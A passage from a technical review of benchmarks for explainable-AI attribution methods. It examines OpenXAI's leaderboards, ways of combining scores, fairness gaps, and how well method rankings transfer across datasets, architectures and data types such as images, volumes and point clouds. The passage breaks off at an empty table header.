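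OpenXAI's leaderboards were still online in January 2026, but they covered only six of the eight datasets, and some cells read "TBD". Each board had six entries, the same as the number of methods built into OpenXAI, so outside developers do not appear to have added any. The software is available, but there is little sign of active maintenance. In March 2026, SourcePulse's *OpenXAI by AI4LIFE-GROUP*, a page from a third-party software tracker, showed that the last change to the code was about a year old and that there were no new issues or pull requests in the previous 30 days. OpenXAI's *quick start* guide still gives evaluation commands that differ from those in the 2024 revision.

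The leaderboards also differ from the results in the 2024 revision. For the logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit, gradient times input has a PGI of 0.098 on the leaderboard, ahead of the gradient and Integrated Gradients, both at 0.066. In the revision, it is behind them, at 0.013 while both are at 0.024.

Some of the leaderboard scores look like errors. On the same board, the gradient and another method both have a perfect rank correlation with the coefficients, but their PGI scores are 0.066 and 0.277. PGI uses only the order of the features, so two methods that order them identically should have almost the same score. The leaderboard may have sorted features by signed score for PGI but by absolute score for the agreement measures. On German Credit, gradient times input has the same eight faithfulness scores, to three decimal places, as on the synthetic data. Someone probably copied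 that row from one board to the other.

### Libraries of measures and benchmarks

A library of measures lets users score attributions for their own models, while a benchmark also fixes the data and models and publishes the results. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 17 toolkits that can evaluate explanations. Only five came with datasets that had known explanations, and three of those, including OpenXAI, let users benchmark methods on the data.

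Quantus is a library with 37 measures but no datasets or published rankings, according to *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024). BEExAI itself combines a library with a benchmark. In *Compare-xAI* (2022), Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues built a benchmark from small tests, each with an expected pattern in the explanation. The SHAP software library also has benchmarking tools, which mainly compare ways of estimating SHAP values.

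| Project | Purpose | Data | Models | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Library of measures | The user's images, tables or time series | The user's neural networks | 37, including 12 for faithfulness and 12 for stability |
| BEExAI | Library and published rankings | 53 tables, for classification and regression | Seven types supported; a neural network and XGBoost in the published results | 9: six for faithfulness, one for stability, two for simplicity |
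| Compare-xAI | Published test scores | Mostly small artificial tables | A model trained for each test | 22 tests in five categories |
| SHAP benchmark | Tools for comparing estimators | Examples with tables, text and images | Depends on the example | Running time and the effect of masking features |

One of Compare-xAI's tests uses a tree model trained on the rule "80 if the patient has both a cough and a fever, otherwise 0". The two symptoms play identical roles, so a method passes if it gives them equal importance. In a second test, a cough alone adds 10, and a method must rank cough above fever to pass. These tests avoid the choice between coefficients and contributions because they check only for a pattern that any reasonable attribution should show.

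Belaid and colleagues run each method once, with default settings and no fixed random seed, to imitate typical use. Careful tuning might therefore improve the scores.

BEExAI's results are very different from OpenXAI's. In BEExAI's tests on neural networks, a version of SHAP called Shapley value sampling came first on more than 59% of the datasets for each of four faithfulness measures, and no other method came first on more than 12%. OpenXAI places SHAP near the bottom on PGI.

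The likely reason is how the two benchmarks change the features. BEExAI replaces features with zero in its published results, which favours contribution methods, whereas PGI adds small noise, which favours methods that estimate slopes. The benchmarks also use different datasets and SHAP estimators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the replacement value.

### Rules for combining scores

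The simplest rule is to average the raw scores, but this gives more weight to datasets where scores vary more. Over OpenXAI's eight neural networks, the mean PGI is 0.105 for the gradient and 0.071 for gradient times input. The Adult Income dataset alone accounts for 60% of that difference.

A perfect method can have different raw scores on different datasets. On OpenXAI's leaderboards, the highest possible feature agreement is 0.857 for COMPAS and 0.957 for HELOC. The leaderboards appear to take the area under the curve from K = 1 to K = n, where n is the number of features, and divide it by n. A perfect curve has a height of 1 and a width of n − 1, so its score is (n − 1)/n. A method could seem to do better on HELOC than on COMPAS just because HELOC has more features.

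Software can also change the scale. Le and colleagues computed infidelity (lower is better) for three methods on one image of a handwritten digit, using the original code and three toolkits with their default settings. Integrated Gradients ranked first, GradientSHAP second and the gradient last in all four. But the gradient's score was 1.3 times that of Integrated Gradients in the Captum toolkit and 216 times in Quantus. An average of raw scores would therefore depend heavily on which toolkit was used.

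Averaging ranks instead of raw scores keeps differences in scale from affecting the result. For each dataset or measure, the best method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, with tied methods sharing the average of their ranks. However, a negligible lead counts as much as a large one.

Pairwise win odds compare two methods at a time. For methods A and B,

odds of A over B = (wins + ½ ties) / (losses + ½ ties)

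where a win is a dataset or measure on which A scores better. Odds above 1 favour A. On PGI for the neural networks, the gradient beats Integrated Gradients on four datasets, loses on one and ties on three, so its odds are 5.5/2.5 = 2.2. On RRS, Integrated Gradients wins on all eight. Pooling the 16 comparisons gives the gradient odds of 5.5/10.5 = 0.52, so Integrated Gradients is now ahead.

The results also depend on how a tie is defined. The standard errors on PGI are around 0.004. If a win required a lead of more than 0.008, or about two standard errors, the gradient would win only on the synthetic data and tie on the other seven datasets, and its odds on PGI would fall to 1.3.

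The odds that one method outranks another do not depend on which other methods are in the comparison, as an average rank does. But these odds may not produce a ranking. If three datasets rank three methods as ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with odds of 2 to 1.

Sithakoul and colleagues count how often each method comes first. A method that is always a close second gets a count of zero. Similar methods can also split the first places, such as KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, which estimate the same quantity. To reduce these problems, Sithakoul and colleagues also report how often each method is in the top two.

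Compare-xAI averages the test scores within each category and then averages the five categories, so a test in a small category counts for more than a test in a large one. The tests that apply to a method also depend on which models it can explain, and the average method is eligible for only 12.3 tests. Two methods can get the same overall score on different sets of tests. Half of the methods scored between 0.70 and 0.85, so the choice of tests could easily affect their order.

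Belaid and colleagues plot these scores against running time instead of turning them into a complete ranking. They then identify the Pareto front, the set of methods that no other method beats on one criterion without being worse on another. The user decides how much speed matters.

### The weight given to faithfulness and stability

OpenXAI does not combine faithfulness and stability into one score, so anyone who wants a single winner has to choose how to weight them. Results for the neural network on the synthetic data show how much this choice matters. PGI measures faithfulness (higher is better) and log RRS measures stability (lower is better).

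| Method | PGI | Log RRS | PGI rank | RRS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.117 | 20.60 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient | 0.116 | 4.23 | 2.5 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.116 | 30.62 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 0.109 | 4.13 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 2.51 | 5 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.092 | 9.74 | 6 | 4 |

If faithfulness has a weight of w, a method's combined rank is

w · (PGI rank) + (1 − w) · (RRS rank)

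With equal weights, the gradient has the best combined rank, 2.75, and Integrated Gradients, LIME and gradient times input tie at 3. Another option is to rescale each measure so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1, then take the weighted average. The next table shows which weights on faithfulness put each method first.

| Rule | Integrated Gradients wins | Gradient wins | LIME wins |
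|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | Below 44% | 44% to 57% | Above 57% |
| Rescaled scores, with log RRS | Below 10% | 10% to 94% | Above 94% |
| Rescaled scores, with RRS itself | Only at 0% | Up to 0.1% | Above 0.1% |

Taking the logarithm of RRS changes the winner at most weights. Without it, SmoothGrad's RRS is so large that the other five methods all get rescaled stability scores of almost exactly 1. Stability then hardly distinguishes them, and LIME wins because of its tiny lead in PGI.

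That lead is only 0.001, while the standard errors are 0.004. If LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad had the same PGI rank, LIME would never win outright under the rank-based rule, and the gradient would win at any weight between 40% and 100%. The ranking also depends on which methods are compared. With equal weights, removing LIME and SmoothGrad leaves the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients tied.

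A weighted average can even reward an attribution that gives every feature the same score, which is perfectly stable but uninformative. Its PGI would be about 0.053, the PGI of random attributions. If this comparison included it, it would have the best combined rank whenever faithfulness had a weight below one third. A benchmark can prevent this by requiring a method to beat random attributions on faithfulness before counting its stability.

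The Pareto front needs no weights, but it is less decisive. It excludes only SHAP and SmoothGrad, leaving four of the six methods.

### Fairness as a gap between groups

OpenXAI's fairness measure tests whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. It averages a measure such as PGU separately for the majority and minority groups, and takes the difference:

fairness gap = |average for group 1 − average for group 2|

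In the published results for German Credit and Adult Income, the groups are men and women.

In the OpenXAI results described earlier, gradient times input and SHAP had the most notable PGU gaps on Adult Income with logistic regression. On the leaderboard for the same dataset and model type, however, gradient times input has a smaller PGU gap (0.002) than Integrated Gradients (0.004) or the gradient (0.006). So whether gradient times input is less fair than the gradient depends on which version of OpenXAI's results one uses.

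A method can have a small gap between groups and still give poor explanations. For example, if one method has a PGI of 0.08 for men and 0.06 for women, and another has 0.03 for both, the second has no gap but is less faithful for both groups. The gap is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group gets the worse explanations. The two averages are therefore more informative than the gap alone.

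The fairness gap measures how much the faithfulness of explanations differs between groups, not whether the model's decisions are fair. A model that discriminates against women could have a gap of zero if its explanations were equally faithful for women and men.

OpenXAI's choice of groups is another limit. The Give Me Some Credit dataset includes each customer's age, and United States law restricts age discrimination in lending, so OpenXAI could compare explanations for older and younger customers. Its leaderboards give no fairness scores for this dataset, on the grounds that it has no protected attributes.

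## Transfer between datasets and model architectures

A ranking of explanation methods is most likely to transfer when the data type stays the same and only the dataset or the model changes. OpenXAI offers only a small test of this, with eight datasets and two kinds of model, but several larger studies use a wider range of both.

### Three methods on 32 tabular datasets

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification datasets with 748 to 76,000 records and 4 to 1,776 features. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and uses the change in the prediction as the feature's score. The team trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset, so the study covers the tree ensembles that OpenXAI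 leaves out.

For each dataset, Pereira and colleagues explained up to five cases per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five per class that all three got wrong. They then grouped the models by F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. Ten bands from 50% to 100%, each split into correct and wrong predictions, give 20 averages for every method on each of five measures:

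- Faithfulness Estimate is the correlation between the features' scores and the changes in the prediction when the evaluator replaces those features.
- Selectivity follows the prediction as features disappear in order of importance, like deletion.
- Average sensitivity is the typical change in the attribution over 20 slightly altered inputs.
- Maximum sensitivity is the largest such change.
- Complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few features get most of the importance.

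The table gives the lowest and highest of the 20 averages. Higher is better for Faithfulness Estimate (Pereira and colleagues report it with the sign reversed), and lower is better for the other metrics.

| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation | Order across the 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 | Ablation, SHAP, LIME in 19 |
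| Selectivity | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 | Ablation first in 14, by small margins |
| Average sensitivity | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 | SHAP last in 20; LIME and ablation first in 10 each |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.21 to 3.14 | 0.52 to 12.80 | LIME first in 20 |
| Complexity | 2.43 to 4.97 | 2.57 to 5.22 | 1.48 to 3.18 | Ablation, LIME, SHAP in 20 |

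The order on Faithfulness Estimate looks very stable, but feature ablation ranks first because of how the measure works. In the three-feature model, replacing the features with zero one at a time changes the logit by 0.2, 3 and −1. Feature ablation uses these changes as its scores, and Faithfulness Estimate correlates the scores with the same changes, so the result is exactly 1. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the method and the measure use similar logic.

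Selectivity has been suggested as a fairer comparison. On it, the three methods never differ by more than 0.041 within a group, so the clear faithfulness ranking almost disappears. The order of LIME and Kernel SHAP on Faithfulness Estimate is more informative, although LIME's settings may explain part of it. Pereira and colleagues suspect that LIME's low and variable scores come from the size of the neighbourhood it samples.

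The best-scoring method changes regularly only for average sensitivity. Within each F1 band, the same method scores best for correct and wrong predictions, so the change seems to depend on which datasets and models fall into the band. In four of the 20 groups, LIME's average sensitivity is higher than its maximum sensitivity, which is impossible if both come from the same altered inputs.

The study is limited as a test of transfer mainly because it reports no rankings for individual datasets. Each band averages over several models, so a ranking that holds for the averages can reverse for some models. In the 65% to 70% band, for example, LIME's Faithfulness Estimate for correct predictions ranges from −0.34 to 0.98 across models.

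Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends more on the complexity of the dataset than on the accuracy of the model. Complexity scores correlate with the number of features (0.71). Some of this correlation is automatic, because the highest possible entropy for n features is ln(n), which rises with n. Ayad (2025) tested explanation methods on tree-based models while varying noise, feature correlations and class imbalance, and similarly advises choosing a method according to the dataset's characteristics.

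### Convolutional networks on four image datasets

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark with separate rankings for individual combinations of dataset and model. It compares eight methods, including the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP, on six convolutional networks. The four datasets contain satellite images, food photographs, scenes, and general photographs from ImageNet.

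The benchmark removes pixels in two orders and records how far the network's accuracy falls. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the benchmark removes the most important pixels first and slowly when it removes the least important first. Duan and colleagues tested 13 of the 24 possible pairs of dataset and network in both orders, which gives 26 rankings.

They then compared rankings for three networks on three of the datasets. They call a rank correlation strong if it is above 0.8.

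| What changes | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 18 | 2 |
| The dataset | 18 | 5 |
| The removal order | 9 | 0 |

The two strong correlations between networks were both between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on the food photographs. Individual methods changed rank considerably. For example, Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet but ranked third from last with the same architecture on the food photographs.

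The threshold of 0.8 is fairly strict for eight methods. Two rankings that differ only in swapping the first and fourth methods have a correlation of 0.79. Unrelated rankings would exceed 0.8 only about 1% of the time, so five strong correlations out of 18 is well above chance. The results show some transfer, though it is weak. A larger benchmark that also covers 3D data found more agreement.

Rankings were much more stable within one training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the satellite images. With either removal order, the final ranking differed in only one respect from those after 100 and 150 passes, so the measurements are probably not mostly noise. But all four versions of the network came from the same starting weights. Retraining the same architecture from new random weights would show how much of the variation between networks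 is due to architecture and how much to chance in training.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether ROAD's pixel replacement makes rankings more consistent. They applied it to two dataset-network pairs, with both removal orders, and found no strong correlation among the four rankings. ROAD's rankings agree closely with those from retraining, but they evidently don't hold when the dataset and network change.

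### One leaderboard from 26 rankings

Meta-Rank combines its rankings with a version of the pairwise win odds described earlier. If P is the share of cases in which method A ranks above method B, the benchmark looks for scores κ such that

κ(A) − κ(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If A beats B in 20 of the 26 cases, the odds are 20 to 6 and the scores should differ by 1.20. Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight scores, so the scores usually fit them only approximately. The formula needs a correction when one method wins every case, because the odds are then infinite.

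Gradient times input scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07 and DeepLIFT at 1.08. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. The other five methods had negative scores, down to −3.97 for Deconvolution, an early relative of Guided Backpropagation. The gap between the top two scores corresponds to gradient times input beating Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases, or between 14 and 15 out of 26.

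All three leading methods measure contributions, as one would expect from a benchmark that removes pixels. The leaderboard also depends on the choice of cases. Ten of the 26 use satellite images and only four use scenes, so a method that suits satellite images has an advantage. Because the rankings differ so much, the overall winner may not be the best choice for a new dataset or network.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

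Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers because most of the methods they tested were designed for convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to exchange information between them. Nishankar and colleagues compared one convolutional network, ResNet-50, with seven transformers that use different kinds of attention. They used the same ImageNet photographs throughout, so only the model varied.

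Their main result uses the Pointing Game, which scores a method by the share of images where the highest point of its attribution map falls inside a rectangle around the object. For the 11 methods that work on all eight models, the mean Spearman correlation between the models' rankings is 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is only 0.17. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention.

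These correlations are about where the map peaks, not how faithful it is, because a network may rely on the background.

Much of the disagreement comes from two methods, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM ranks first or joint first on five of the six models without linear attention, and fifth on the other. It ranks last on EfficientViT-B2, just below Grad-CAM++. Without these two methods, the mean correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87. SmoothGrad, which has the best average rank of the 11 methods, scores 0.97 on ResNet-50 and 0.92 on EfficientViT-B2.

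The Pointing Game results mainly show that CAM methods don't transfer to linear attention. Nishankar and colleagues suggest this is because Grad-CAM relies on each position in the network's last feature map describing the corresponding part of the image, while linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every position. In a check on 20 images, EfficientViT's last feature map varied about half as much across positions as that of Swin, a transformer whose attention works within small windows.

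### Boxes and exact outlines

A random point scores about 0.6 on this version of the Pointing Game because the rectangles it must land in cover 59% of the image on average. The rectangles are large partly because they include background. For example, a fishing rod placed diagonally across a photograph fills only a few per cent of the pixels, but its rectangle covers the whole image.

The test is also too easy to separate the best methods clearly, since eight of the 11 score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50. Because the objects are usually near the middle, a program that always put its peak at the centre of the image would probably score well above 0.6 without using the model. Adding this program as a baseline would reveal the weakness, which a random control does not.

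Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the whole attribution map falls inside the object's exact outline. The outlines cover 18% of the image on average, so a random map scores 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image.

| Model | Grad-CAM, peak in box | VarGrad, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, share in outline |
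|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

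Grad-CAM's perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, so up to half of each map lies outside the object. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight models, up from four. Grad-CAM still fails on EfficientViT-B2.

Using outlines instead of boxes does not make the rankings much more consistent. For the six methods that Nishankar and colleagues scored both ways, the mean rank correlation between models is about 0.4 with outlines and 0.3 with boxes. Besides using different target shapes, the two tests differ in that the Pointing Game uses only the highest point of the map, while the outline test uses the whole map.

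### Transfer on other measures

Nishankar and colleagues report a mean rank correlation only for the Pointing Game, but their significance tests contain enough information to calculate it for the other measures. For each measure, they used a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others across the models. With k methods, m models and a test statistic of χ², the mean rank correlation between models is

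(χ² / (k − 1) − 1) / (m − 1)

For the Pointing Game, χ² is 34.6. With 11 methods and eight models, this gives a correlation of (34.6/10 − 1)/7 = 0.35, which matches the published figure. The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

| Measure | Quality | χ² | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | Concentration of the map | 61.6 | 0.74 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Stability | 36.8 | 0.38 |
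| Pointing Game | Location of the peak | 34.6 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Faithfulness | 22.9 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | 8.6 | −0.02 |

The ranking of methods by sparseness transfers best, but sparseness is a weak indicator of quality. Nishankar and colleagues point out that it partly reflects resolution, so a method that scores large patches can look more selective than one that scores single pixels. Because resolution often stays the same when the model changes, the ranking does too.

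The rankings on faithfulness transfer worst. For Faithfulness Correlation, this is because the measure is noisy. It changes 20 random sets of pixels in each image and correlates the resulting changes in the output with the attribution scores. With only 20 sets, the correlation for a single image would typically be about 0.23 above or below zero even if the two were unrelated. The published standard deviations for single images are 0.22 to 0.25, about what chance would produce, so rankings based on this measure are close to random on every model.

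Faithfulness Estimate distinguishes the methods somewhat better, although the differences are not quite significant after correcting for the five measures tested. Grad-CAM scores 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The low correlation of 0.18 could reflect real differences between architectures, noise, or both.

Some methods are unstable only on certain models. Grad-CAM++ has a maximum sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a quantity that can pass through zero. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens more often when every patch attends to every other. A few images dominate the average. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with ViT-B/16, the median was 2.03 but the worst image scored 523.

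### Limits of the comparison

The eight models have between about 9 million and 88 million parameters, and the study does not separate the effect of size from that of architecture. The two EfficientViT models share the same kind of attention, but Grad-CAM scores 0.70 on the smaller one and 0.55 on the larger. Nishankar and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about the direction of the failures, not their exact magnitude. They also used only one seed for the methods that rely on random sampling.

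Software choices also affect scores. Grad-CAM's maximum sensitivity on ViT-B/16, averaged over the images, was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the repeat, which used a different implementation. A difference in scores between two architectures could therefore come partly from how the software applies a method to each.

Some scores also seem to come from fewer images than the 1,000 that Nishankar and colleagues describe. For PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1, all 33 Pointing Game scores are even hundredths, such as 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92. Using 50 images would produce only even hundredths, while with 1,000 images about half should be odd. The Faithfulness Correlation scores are also more consistent with 50 images. Their standard deviation is 0.031, and pure noise would give about 0.033 if averaged over 50 images and 0.007 if averaged over 1,000.

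With 50 images, a Pointing Game score of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.04. On MobileViT-v2, nine of the 11 methods score between 0.88 and 0.92, so their order would be mostly due to chance. Such errors push rank correlations towards zero, so the true correlation between models may be higher than 0.35.

### From photographs to medical images

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR) compares 11 methods across different models and image datasets. The datasets are ImageNet and ten medical datasets, which range from CT scans to photographs of skin. The three models are ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions.

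Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. In their main table, SmoothGrad comes first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. They conclude that users should choose a method to suit the architecture and the type of image, and provide a guide for doing so.

The results in the supplement do not support these winners. For Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the main table gives an average rank of 2.67, but the supplement gives 4.50. When the supplement's ranks are averaged over all 11 datasets, a combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad comes first on ViT-Base, ahead of Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, all 11 methods have average ranks between 5.7 and 6.6, and random ordering would be expected to give 6. Two of the six measures have identical scores throughout, although their definitions differ, so the same scores are counted twice.

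The supplement's individual scores are more useful, because they allow a comparison on one measure at a time. These are the rank correlations between models on ImageNet for insertion and deletion:

| Models | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and ViT-Base | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| ViT-Base and CLIP | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The insertion rankings transfer well between these architectures, and the deletion rankings transfer less well. But Picard and colleagues found that insertion scores mostly reflect how a model handles unfamiliar images, so the insertion rankings may be consistent for reasons other than differences in how faithful the explanations are.

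Changing the image dataset has a larger effect, at least for ResNet-50. Its insertion ranking on ImageNet has an average correlation of −0.05 with its rankings on the ten medical datasets. Grad-CAM ranks first on ImageNet but last on five of the medical datasets. For ViT-Base, the average correlation is 0.46, and Grad-CAM ranks first on ImageNet and on four of the medical datasets. How well a ranking transfers between datasets can therefore depend on the model.

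Kowsar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's broad maps suit photographs with one compact object, while signs of disease are often spread out and subtle. Poor models are another possible cause. On two of the medical datasets, ResNet-50 assigned nearly every image to the same class, and a ranking of explanation methods on such a model has little bearing on how they would rank on a model that works.

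## Transfer between tables, images, text and 3D data

Agarwal and colleagues tested OpenXAI only on tables, but they describe its methods and measures as "general enough to be applicable to other data modalities". This is largely right as far as computation goes. PGI needs only a model, an ordering of the features and a way to change them, and RIS needs two inputs and their attributions. All of these are available for images, sentences and 3D scans.

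Even if a measure can be computed on another data type, it may no longer separate good attributions from random ones, and it may rank the methods differently. Results on tabular data cannot show whether either will happen, because several other things change along with the data type.

### What changes with the data type

Images usually have far more features than tables. COMPAS has seven, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Changing a single pixel rarely affects a prediction noticeably, so evaluators of image models usually change many pixels at once. Methods that fit a linear model to samples, such as LIME, need many more samples for images unless they group the pixels first.

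Neighbouring features also depend on each other, but PGI adds independent noise to each one. This noise could have almost no effect on a region that the model relies on heavily. Suppose an image model responds to the average of 100 neighbouring pixels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each pixel mostly cancels out, typically moving the average by about 0.1/√100 = 0.01. If all 100 pixels shifted together by 0.1, the average would move by 0.1.

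In some data, it isn't clear what a feature is. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and the gradient has a value for each number. The evaluator has to combine these values to get one score per word. If a word's embedding had just two numbers, with contributions of 3 and −3, adding them would give a score of 0, while taking their Euclidean norm would give 4.2, so the same word could rank as the least or the most important in the sentence depending on the method.

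Finally, a way of replacing input values that is plausible for one data type may make no sense for another. Adding a little noise to an income gives another possible income, but adding it to the embedding of a word such as "excellent" usually gives a vector that matches no word. Networks for point clouds often require a fixed number of points, so an evaluator may have to move a point instead of removing it. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) note in *AIM* that masking sound recordings can introduce silence or abrupt breaks in the pattern of frequencies.

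### LATEC's design

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark that covers images, volumes (3D grids of values, such as CT scans) and point clouds (sets of points on the surface of an object).

| Data type | Datasets | Convolutional networks | Transformer | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, retinal scans, satellite images | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 | DeiT | 17 |
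| Volumes | Adrenal glands, organs, blood vessels | 3D ResNet-18, 3D EfficientNet-B0 | Simple3DFormer | 17 |
| Point clouds | Faces and two sets of everyday objects | PointNet, DGCNN | PC Transformer | 14 |

The 17 methods include LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, three CAM methods and three attention-based methods, which work only on transformers. Klein and colleagues left the CAM methods out of the point-cloud tests. Of the 20 measures, 11 assess faithfulness, six assess stability (including OpenXAI's RIS, ROS and RRS) and three assess complexity. These choices give 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and measure, each scored on 50 inputs.

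To rank the methods for one data type, the team takes the median of the 50 scores and averages these medians across the nine dataset-network pairs. It then ranks the methods on each measure and averages the ranks within each group of measures.

Two design choices limit what LATEC's rankings can show. LATEC keeps only positive attributions, so feature c in the three-feature model, which contributes −1, would look the same as a feature with no effect. It also doesn't include random attributions for comparison, so we can't tell from a method's rank whether it beats chance.

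### Disagreement between measures

Klein and colleagues tested whether measures of the same quality agree about an explanation method. For each combination of method, dataset and network, they used Levene's test to check whether the ranks these measures gave the method varied less than random ranks would. At their significance level, about 10% of combinations would pass by chance.

On images, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, a CAM method. High agreement does not mean a method did well, since KernelSHAP scored poorly on most faithfulness measures. Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP, is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference inputs, and DeepLIFT SHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values.

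A method's rank can depend heavily on the measure used. On images, LRP Attention, which combines attention with layer-wise relevance propagation, ranks first on three faithfulness measures but 16th or 17th, among the worst, on three others.

Some disagreements between measures arise because an explanation method works similarly to one of them. Occlusion covers large regions of an image, and it ranks third on a measure that also replaces regions. It ranks between 12th and 16th on three measures that change smaller groups of pixels. Measures also disagree when one was designed to correct another's flaws. On images, ROAD's rankings correlate negatively with those from the pixel-removal measures it was meant to improve.

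Klein and colleagues conclude that the data type has no substantial effect on how much the measures disagree. They base this on the standard deviation of the ranks, which depends on how many methods are ranked. For faithfulness in their main results, it averages 4.0 on images, where random ranks for 17 methods would give 4.9, and 3.7 on point clouds, where random ranks for 14 methods would give 4.0. Disagreement is therefore much closer to chance on point clouds, even though the standard deviation is slightly lower.

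The mean rank correlation between measures makes the difference clearer. It follows from the published ranks, using the same formula as for the architectures in the previous section. For the 11 faithfulness measures, the Friedman statistic is 50.6 on images and 14.5 on point clouds, so the mean correlations are

images: (50.6/16 − 1)/10 = 0.22

point clouds: (14.5/13 − 1)/10 = 0.01

The faithfulness measures give only weakly similar rankings of explanation methods on images and almost unrelated rankings on point clouds. The average faithfulness ranking on point clouds is therefore weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

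### Faithfulness rankings on three data types

Klein and colleagues find that rankings depend strongly on the data type. The table gives the mean faithfulness rank of each of the 14 methods that LATEC tested on images, volumes and point clouds. Lower is better, and the average rank is 9 for images and volumes and 7.5 for point clouds.

| Method | Images (of 17) | Volumes (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
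|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Expected Gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient times input | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 7.5 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| LRP Attention | 7.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 7.6 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Rollout Attention | 8.8 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Occlusion | 9.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Raw Attention | 9.4 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
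| Gradient | 10.7 | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| LRP | 12.5 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| LIME | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

LIME ranks last on images and first on point clouds. Spearman's correlation between the image and point-cloud rankings in this table is −0.06, calculated here from the original paper's unrounded mean ranks because the paper doesn't report a correlation between data types. Unrelated rankings of 14 methods typically give a correlation about 0.28 above or below zero, so there is no sign that the order transfers.

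LIME and KernelSHAP account for much of the low correlation. Without them, it rises to 0.32, which is still weak. The correlations for the 11 individual measures range from −0.62 to 0.45, so averaging the measures does not hide strong agreement on any of them.

The same calculation for every pair of data types and every group of measures gives these correlations:

| Data types | Faithfulness | Stability | Complexity |
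|---|---|---|---|
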